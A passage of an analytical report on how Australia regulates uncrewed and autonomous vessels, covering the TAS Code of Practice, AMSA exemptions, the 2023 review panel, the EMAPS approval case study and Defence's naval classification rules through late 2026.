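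An equivalent regulator for all autonomous systems could treat matters such as data and privacy consistently, and concentrate software expertise that AMSA and CASA would otherwise have to recruit separately. But a vessel's software is hard to separate from the rest of it. A faulty radar, a poor steering algorithm and an inattentive remote operator might together cause a collision, and AMSA and the new regulator would have to agree on who was responsible for what. AMSA had only a few dozen uncrewed vessels to regulate, so it could more easily have hired some software engineers.

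### What the panel recommended

The Department of Infrastructure published the panel's final report, *Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation and Costs and Charging* (2023), in September 2023. The report supported much of what TAS wanted on certificates, but considerably less of its other proposals.

| What TAS wanted | What the panel decided |
|---|---|
| Marine orders that determine which vessels need certificates | Recommended, using regulations or marine orders |
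| More flexible accreditation of surveyors | Recommended a review that would consider it |
| New definitions of crew and master | Left for AMSA and industry to consider |
| A wider exclusion for defence vessels | Left for AMSA and industry to consider |
| A better process for testing | Left for AMSA and industry to consider |
| Sandboxes, trusted-partner exemptions and a separate regulator | In none of the 12 recommendations |

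The change in the first row is the most important because it would remove the main reason uncrewed vessels needed exemptions. The panel said that requiring certificates for all vessels was unnecessary for safety and that regulating through exemptions was not good practice. Its main example was a tourism operator's fleet of canoes. Exemptions had become common for ordinary small boats as well as robots, so TAS had allies with no interest in autonomy. The Western Australian Fishing Industry Council's *Latest report explores new vessel-build trends in Australia* gives figures of 957 non-survey vessels and 363 with certificates of survey. In the panel's first consultation, 61 per cent of respondents wanted reform and another 26 per cent thought the system unfit for purpose.

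The panel also wanted AMSA to set tailored standards for novel vessels, such as uncrewed ones. Its draft would have required high-risk vessels to comply with the Navigation Act. Horne had objected that a vessel could be unusual or complex without being dangerous, and that many autonomous vessels posed less risk than old fishing trawlers still operating under lenient historical rules. Others in the industry doubted that the change would improve safety, and the panel replaced it with standards matched to a vessel's risk.

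Horne had warned that a taskforce on the definitions would go back over issues already discussed at length. It could also only make recommendations to the department, not change the regulations. The panel responded by replacing the temporary taskforce with a permanent arrangement between AMSA and industry. This group would look for new technologies before anyone applied for an exemption, and would consider testing and licensing as well as definitions. This broadened the task but did nothing about the delay. Three years after Horne's work on the 2020 reform package, the definition of "crew" was still being discussed.

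The federal government needed the agreement of every state and the Northern Territory to amend the regulations on what counts as a domestic commercial vessel. The panel recommended removing this requirement, despite objections from state governments that doing so could leave gaps in regulation. The panel expected the government to use the change mainly to bring vessels under the law, whereas TAS wanted tiny submersibles excluded from it.

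The panel also disagreed in part with the claim that the law could not deal with autonomous systems. It noted that the general safety duty in section 14 already covers people who design, build, maintain or modify vessels that use emerging technology. Developers of steering software therefore already had some legal responsibility for safety, but they lacked a standard for how to fulfil it.

Horne had asked for a measurable way to decide which vessels were riskier, which would be hard to provide with the data AMSA had. Owners had to report deaths, serious injuries, lost vessels and significant damage, but the Department of Infrastructure report notes that the rules did not cover near misses. The panel also believed that many incidents went unreported. The owner of an uncrewed vessel that narrowly missed a yacht would not have to tell AMSA, so few recorded accidents would be weak evidence that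 such vessels were safe. The panel recommended a long-term data strategy and a power to require more kinds of report.

None of these recommendations changed the law by itself. WAFIC's *Federal Minister responds to industry submissions on AMSA reviews* records that in February 2024 Catherine King, the federal transport minister, said the government was preparing its response. AMSA could make some changes within its existing powers. WAFIC's *AMSA unveils roadmap for emerging DCV technologies* reports that AMSA merged its domestic vessel standards and emerging technology teams into one section, which sets the National Standard and adapts the rules to new technology. This resembles one of the panel's options, a permanent team within AMSA, although the panel also wanted industry to be more directly involved.

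### What a sandbox would add

The best evidence on how exemptions worked partly supports keeping them. Humphries and colleagues did case studies of the approval of RangerBot and CoralAUV between 2020 and 2022, because most earlier research had examined the legal texts without following anyone through the process. Horne co-wrote the study, and TAS and Queensland paid for part of the work. The evidence came from the applicants, so the study describes AMSA's decisions only as applicants saw them.

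Humphries and colleagues objected to case-by-case approval but concluded that it had been good at spreading information. AMSA's staff learned how the robots worked, and the developers, many of whom came from outside shipbuilding, learned what concerned a maritime regulator. Humphries and colleagues thought that this exchange had contributed to reforms such as the Code of Practice. If so, writing detailed rules in 2018 might have put the wrong requirements into law before the regulator understood the machines.

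However, they found no evidence that AMSA had kept what it learned from individual applications for use in later decisions. They also did not see AMSA and the marine park authority working together. The park authority set conditions for the trials, the applicants (AIMS and QUT) passed these on to AMSA, and AMSA largely adopted them. Individual officials may have learned a great deal from the exemptions, but the next applicant would benefit only if those officials still worked there and handled the case.

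WAFIC takes a more favourable view of the existing system, citing automated and remotely operated vessels already working in offshore aquaculture as a sign that it can adapt. These vessels show that owners could get approval, but they are not evidence against TAS's main complaint, which was that approval was slow, expensive and hard to predict.

A sandbox would add little to AMSA's legal powers, because AMSA could already allow trials without certificates and attach conditions to them. But it could make trials better organised. AMSA could publish the limits in advance, let a trial run for the two years that a development cycle takes, require participants to report faults and near misses, and use the results to revise its rules. AMSA could probably do most of this through a well-designed general exemption.

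The September 2022 showcase at ReefWorks was a small example of this kind of learning. A sandbox would be more informative than a short demonstration because it would also cover the months when software changed and equipment failed.

A sandbox that relied on specific exemptions could not accept more danger in order to learn more, because those exemptions must not jeopardise safety. The IMO's 2019 guidelines on trials of autonomous ships similarly call for at least as much safety, security and environmental protection as existing rules provide. Developers would therefore need to run trials where a failure would do little harm, such as on a test range with few other users.

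### The risks of trusting industry

Trusted-partner status would save time because an organisation would be judged once instead of machine by machine. However, an organisation's good record is weak evidence about a machine whose workings it cannot inspect. The device at AIMS that tried to return to China is a good reason for caution. AIMS was an experienced marine operator and one of Horne's own examples of a trusted partner, yet it could not foresee the fault.

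A safer version would limit the exemption to certain areas and types of vessel, and require the partner to tell AMSA about significant software changes. AMSA could also inspect some operations at random, as the panel recommended for owners of small vessels who self-declare that they qualify for a survey exemption. Even then, the status would favour established institutions over new companies with no safety record, although TAS had set out to help small and medium-sized businesses.

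Industry-written codes carry a related risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Stamp warns of this in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*. The risk is greater when the companies know much more about the technology than the regulator does. Humphries and colleagues describe something close to this in Australia, where developers were creating the safety management systems and risk evaluation methods that AMSA then used to regulate them. In the failure analysis, for example, the applicant chose the remedy for each fault.

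Under the panel's proposals, it would matter more who wrote the codes. The panel wanted AMSA to issue Model Codes of Practice that courts could accept as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it. An operator that had followed a code could use that in its defence. If AMSA built on the TAS Code, as Horne wanted, the centre's text could eventually help an operator defend itself after an accident.

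The panel wanted AMSA to develop these codes in consultation with industry, which is a reasonable safeguard if AMSA can tell when industry's advice is wrong. Humphries and colleagues thought that AMSA appeared to lack applied expertise in AI and automation in 2021. Horne also told the panel that amending the law would bring limited benefits unless AMSA delivered its services better. AMSA would need engineers who could question a developer's evidence, whether it was granting exemptions, running a sandbox or approving a code.

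## Use of the tools and the move into Defence regulation, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year the panel reported, the ship design firm Gibbs & Cox Australia was seeking approval for a new uncrewed boat under the existing law. It used TAS's Code of Practice, guidance materials and COLREGs framework to work out what AMSA would require. A case study by Stotz and two other engineers at the firm covers the process from asking whether the boat needed a survey certificate to drafting the applications.

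### Survey or exemption

The boat was EMAPS (Environmentally Powered, Modular Autonomous Platform System). It is 5.85 metres long and normally travels at 6 knots, though it can reach 17. Its software steers it and runs the onboard systems. An operator at a shore control station monitors cameras and ship-tracking data and can take over at any time. The firm intended to keep the prototype under constant supervision and planned to fit radar and laser sensors only to the production version.

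Under AMSA's guidance and the Code, a vessel within the limits of 12 metres and 10 knots could probably avoid a certificate of survey. EMAPS easily met the length limit, but it was unclear whether "operational speed" meant the speed at which a vessel normally works, which for EMAPS was well under 10 knots, or its top speed, which was well over. Stotz and colleagues used top speed, the stricter reading, and concluded that the documents suggested a full survey was needed.

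The Code's kinetic-energy test also seemed to show that EMAPS needed a survey, but the engineers had calculated the energy using speed in knots. If the Code's limit is in joules, EMAPS would pass even at 17 knots. The confusion over units made no practical difference, because the engineers already expected a survey based on the speed limit, and AMSA then advised them to seek an exemption instead.

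According to Stotz and colleagues, the discussion with AMSA centred on the intent of the guidance, which was to direct a vessel like EMAPS towards an exemption. The discussion helped the firm but reflects badly on the documents, because professional ship designers had read both and reached the opposite answer from the regulator on one of the first questions an owner has to settle. An owner who did not ask AMSA might have gone through the full survey system unnecessarily.

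The firm still had to have its boat inspected despite the exemption. It hired accredited surveyors for the hull and the electrical systems to check the plans, the construction and the finished boat. The firm had considered waiting until 2024 to delay the cost, but decided that late design changes would cost more.

### Trials of 14 and 90 days

The firm needed time on the water before it could apply for a long-term exemption from survey. It planned to start with AMSA's permission for sea trials, which lasts up to 14 days. An accredited surveyor must first survey the vessel and sign a statement that it can operate safely during the trials. The owner therefore has to find a surveyor willing to vouch for an uncrewed boat, which is easier if the boat mostly follows the ordinary construction standard.

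After that, the firm would apply to continue under a 90-day permission, which allows almost any temporary use without a unique identifier, certificate of survey or certificate of operation. An owner can apply again when the permission expires, but AMSA does not guarantee another. QUT and AIMS had objected to permits of about the same length for their reef robots. Stotz and colleagues valued the flexibility but warned that applications could take a long time to process. A year of prototype trials would need about four consecutive permissions, and the boat would have to stay ashore if any were refused or delayed.

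EMAPS also needed a certificate of operation and an exemption from the requirement to have crew on board. Its remote crew still had to be competent, but AMSA had no qualification for remote operators. The firm arranged for one person to take a course for operators of uncrewed surface vessels at the Australian Maritime College, which was developing a curriculum with the navy and AMSA. Stotz and colleagues wanted AMSA to require such a course for operating small uncrewed vessels.

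### What the engineers praised and what they missed

The engineers called the three TAS documents "invaluable" for understanding AMSA's processes. They found the worked examples for the two WAM-V catamarans most useful, because these gave them confidence that they had checked the right things. They also praised AMSA's staff for being responsive and giving good advice. QUT and AIMS had a harder time with AMSA between 2020 and 2022. AMSA may have improved since then, but its staff and surveyors were also much more familiar with vessels like a 5.85-metre surface boat than with small submersibles.

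AMSA's guidance asks for a failure mode and effects analysis. Stotz and colleagues identified more risks by writing the boat's operating procedures and emergency plans than by doing this analysis, which they thought could become an arbitrary formality. However, the analysis did reveal areas they had overlooked while writing the procedures, so it seems worth keeping, though not as the only way to identify risks.

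The most serious gaps were in software. In their 16 recommendations, the engineers asked for standards on what autonomy software and control systems must be able to do, on software assurance and on cyber security. They also asked for a process for certifying the software and the shore control station, and for AMSA to specify how a vessel should behave when it loses communications or power, or when another vessel does something dangerous. Horne had told the review panel in 2022 that software standards were lacking, and the Code had not fixed this.

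Other recommendations concerned the overlap between TAS and AMSA. The engineers wanted AMSA to adopt the COLREGs framework, include TAS's guidance and examples in its own documents, and settle on one simpler approach to risk assessment. They also asked for a vessel category based on size and kinetic energy, because EMAPS fitted none of AMSA's existing categories. AMSA's "novel vessel" category covered only autonomous vessels over 12 metres or meant to carry people, and vessels with large batteries.

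The study is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the tools work. It covers one vessel, and the firm had drafted but not yet submitted its exemption applications. The study therefore could not show whether AMSA would accept documents prepared with the Code, or whether the Code would make approval faster. The firm, a ship designer, was also better equipped to follow technical guidance than many of the small companies TAS wanted to help.

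The study was also not fully independent of TAS. It credits Clare East of East Consulting Services with editorial review and feedback. East was also TAS's general manager for law, regulation and assurance, according to the Law and the Future of War podcast episode *Regulation of novel technology*, and had earlier managed maritime regulation at AMSA. The paper's criticisms suggest that East's involvement did not make it promotional, but its praise would be more convincing if nobody at TAS had reviewed it.

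### The user survey

TAS's survey of users could have shown it whether the firm's experience was typical. The survey form, which lists East as the contact, has 13 questions about the RAS-Gateway and the Code. TAS asked whether people had used either tool to get a certificate or other approval, whether they had found the tools useful, how often they had returned to them and what would make them use them more. It explained that the regulatory environment had been "greenfields" when it developed the tools, so the number of users and their needs might have changed since.

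The survey's questions were better suited to measuring satisfaction than results. None covered how long an approval took, what it cost or whether AMSA granted it, although respondents could mention these in their explanations. People who had tried the tools and given up would also be less likely to answer. TAS does not appear to have published the responses, so the survey provides no evidence that the tools saved anyone time.

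### Horne at the Defence regulator

By 2024 Horne, TAS's former head of assurance, had become director of regulation and advocacy at the Office of the Defence Seaworthiness Regulator, which oversees how Defence manages risk at sea. The job dealt with vessels that mostly fell outside AMSA's system once Defence was operating them.

Defence's seaworthiness system sets a goal rather than requiring certificates, as the National Law does. The people responsible for a vessel must make it as likely as possible that the vessel achieves its assigned task, and must eliminate or minimise hazards to personnel, the public and the environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". The same goal applies to a warship, a submarine and a small underwater drone.

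The main document is the seaworthiness case, in which the Defence official in charge of a vessel sets out how it will meet this goal. The official explains in a separate compliance strategy how they will fulfil the system's detailed obligations. If no seaworthiness case covers an autonomous vessel, the official needs a safety case for it and a statement of how Defence intends to operate and support it. The vessel must also be on the Defence Vessel Register or an equivalent.

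Horne and colleagues explain what the safety and environmental part of the case must cover when nobody is on board. There is no crew to repair a fault or limit the damage after an accident. A lost vessel may stay in the ocean, and an underwater vessel may hit marine animals. The risks depend on where and when the vessel operates, since a route that is harmless for most of the year may cross the path of migrating animals. An attacker could also use false GPS signals to divert the vessel without setting off an alarm.

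They argue that the system can handle autonomous vessels, especially if the regulator provides good guidance and stays in close contact with users. This is plausible, because a rule that sets a goal does not assume a vessel has life rafts or a minimum crew, so an official can address the actual risks directly. But such a rule does not specify how much testing is enough, which QUT and AIMS had found to be one of the hardest parts of dealing with AMSA. All seven authors worked for the regulator, and their argument rests more on the structure of the rules than on the record of vessels that had gone through the process.

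In the paper, Horne and colleagues recommend that Defence regulators actively enable tests, trials and operations, work with others in Australia and abroad, and develop the rules. They favour "learning by doing", and give the Autonomous Warrior exercise and TAS's 2022 showcase at ReefWorks as examples. They also describe the TAS Code as a voluntary standard for use while Australia's regulatory frameworks have no technical standards tailored to these vessels.

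These references show that TAS's work reached Defence, but largely through Horne, who wrote the showcase report and co-wrote several of the TAS publications the paper cites. They are not evidence that Defence required anyone to follow the Code.

The legal definition of a defence vessel was still a problem. AMSA could give Defence guidance on whether an autonomous vessel met the definition, but only a court could decide. Horne and colleagues were more optimistic than TAS had been in 2022. They cited legal scholarship, including Horne's own, which suggests that an autonomous vessel could qualify. One argument is that a commander need not oversee every decision, provided the vessel carries out the commander's intent. But when they submitted the paper, no autonomous vessel on the Defence Vessel Register flew the Australian White Ensign or the national flag. Either flag would generally indicate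 that Defence accepted the vessel as a warship or a naval auxiliary.

### The naval classification rules

In May 2024 Defence's new naval classification authority, which is under the same regulator as Horne's office, issued mandatory design rules for naval vessels that can operate without crew on board. These rules are closer to the software standard that civilian owners lacked. They separate tethered vehicles, untethered underwater vehicles and surface vessels, and divide small from large surface vessels at 24 metres (Australian Naval Classification Authority, 2024). The TAS Code covers vessels only up to 12 metres. The operator proposes a vessel's type and the authority makes the final decision.

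The rules then grade each vessel on three separate scales, and use the grades to set performance requirements.

| Level | Remote monitoring | Remote control | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | A person does all the navigation |
| 1 | Critical status only | Emergency stop or abort | Handles some tasks, such as following waypoints |
| 2 | Onboard systems, such as battery level | Steering and propulsion | Avoids collisions, but a person must respond when needed |
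| 3 | Position, speed and nearby objects | Some other functions, such as lights | Pursues goals with little expectation of human help |
| 4 | Live sensor, video and audio feeds | Everything | Completes goals with no expectation of human help |

Separate scales for monitoring, control and autonomy are more informative than a single ranking from "remote" to "autonomous". A disposable underwater vehicle may make all its own decisions while nobody can monitor it. EMAPS would probably score 4 for both monitoring and control, since its operator has camera feeds and can take over completely. It would probably score only 1 or 2 for autonomy, depending on how well its software avoids collisions. The two vessels need different evidence because the safety of EMAPS depends heavily on the communications link and the operator, while the underwater vehicle's depends almost entirely on its software.

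In a second chapter, on control systems, the Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) deals with some of the gaps that the Gibbs & Cox engineers had identified:

- The software must make safe, predictable and reliable decisions for the vessel's intended use.
- It must show commanders in advance what it might do once they start it.
- It must display, record and explain its decisions in plain English.
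- There must be a way to check its performance throughout its design life.
- The manufacturer must have secure processes for updating the software and for returning to an earlier version.

The last two rules address the problem of a certificate that describes software the vessel no longer runs. The plain-English rule would also have helped AIMS with the device that headed for China, because a clear record of its decisions might have revealed the fault much sooner. The rule will be harder to satisfy for software that has learned from data. A neural network does not follow explicit rules that it could log, as a conventional program can, and a separate explanation written for the operator may not give the real reason for a decision.

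The chapter sets no numerical requirements, such as an acceptable failure rate or a minimum number of test hours. These may appear in other parts of the rules. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Division 5* page, a second part provides technical standards and a third gives guidance, including on verification. Neither of the two chapters mentions TAS or its Code. TAS worked on this subject for years, but that does not show that it influenced the rules.

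The rules apply only to naval vessels, so AMSA's surveyors cannot require a civilian boat to meet them. They also do not cover aerial drones, which come under Defence's aviation safety regulations.

### The position in late 2026

Civilian owners still depend on exemptions. In December 2025 AMSA renewed its general exemption from certificates of survey, which runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. The panel had recommended in 2023 that marine orders determine which vessels need certificates. But AMSA's *Marine Safety (Certificates of survey) Exemption 2025* (2025) still exempts vessels from a requirement in the National Law itself, so the recommended change had not taken effect when AMSA signed the exemption.

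The exemption is open to many vessels under 12 metres that stay in sheltered waters and carry few or no passengers. It has categories for tenders, fire service boats and jet skis, among others, but none for uncrewed vessels. A small uncrewed workboat could still qualify under the general category, which has no 10-knot limit. It would have to meet the design and equipment standards for its type, unless AMSA accepted an alternative at least as safe. AMSA cannot approve a "novel vessel" under this exemption. If the term still has the meaning Stotz and colleagues reported, this excludes uncrewed vessels over 12 metres but not smaller ones like EMAPS.

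The law firm Cowell Clarke's *Autonomous maritime vessels* describes the exemptions for vessels that go farther out or operate for longer. A vessel under 12 metres that stays within 15 nautical miles of the mainland can operate for more than 90 days under a separate exemption for restricted offshore operations if it meets certain construction specifications. Owners of other vessels need an exemption from survey and a specific exemption from the certificate of operation. An owner planning to move from a small boat to a 15-metre one would therefore need to make a different set of applications.

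AMSA's stated policy has changed little. Its website still carries the 2020 policy, which AMSA described as covering the "medium term". On its main page about autonomous vessels, last updated in August 2022, AMSA says it is working on a new regulatory approach. The page does not mention the TAS Code, which was four months old at the time of that update. Owners who start with the regulator's website may therefore never learn that the Code exists, which is one reason the Gibbs & Cox engineers wanted AMSA to adopt TAS's materials.

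The engineers also wanted AMSA to stay aligned with the IMO. In 2021 the IMO finished reviewing where its conventions did not fit autonomous ships, and it has since been working on new rules for these ships. Much of this work concerns ships far larger than EMAPS, but a change to the COLREGs would affect even the smallest surface vessel and require TAS's COLREGs framework to be revised.

It is unclear who would do that. Defence set up its cooperative research centres for five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three years, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence CRC*. TAS's original seven years ended in 2025, and an extension could take it to 2028 at the latest. In about 2024, its chief executive, Glen Schafer, was already describing the Code, the RAS-Gateway and a toolkit for responsible AI as part of the centre's "legacy". Schafer told Defence Connect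 that TAS had delivered 23 projects and hoped to continue playing a role.

TAS was probably still working for Defence in 2025. Stoago's *What does DEFENCE CRC TAS LIMITED do for the Australian Government?*, a compilation of contract data, lists four Defence contracts with the company that year, worth A$4.8 million in total. The contracts do not show whether TAS is still operating in late 2026, or whether anyone has money to maintain the tools that Queensland originally paid for.

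In August 2026 the government announced what it called the nation's first Defence Research Centre. The Australian Department of Defence's *New Defence Research Centre to strengthen Australia's defence innovation ecosystem* (2026) describes a new model of partnership that came out of a 2024 strategy. The centre is not a renewal of TAS, although its name is similar to TAS's old title of first Defence Cooperative Research Centre.

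The Code's explanation of exemptions dates from April 2022, and AMSA has since replaced the general exemption from survey at least twice. Its advice on preparing a concept of operations or assessing risk will go out of date slowly, but anyone using the Code to decide which exemption to apply for needs to check it against AMSA's current documents.
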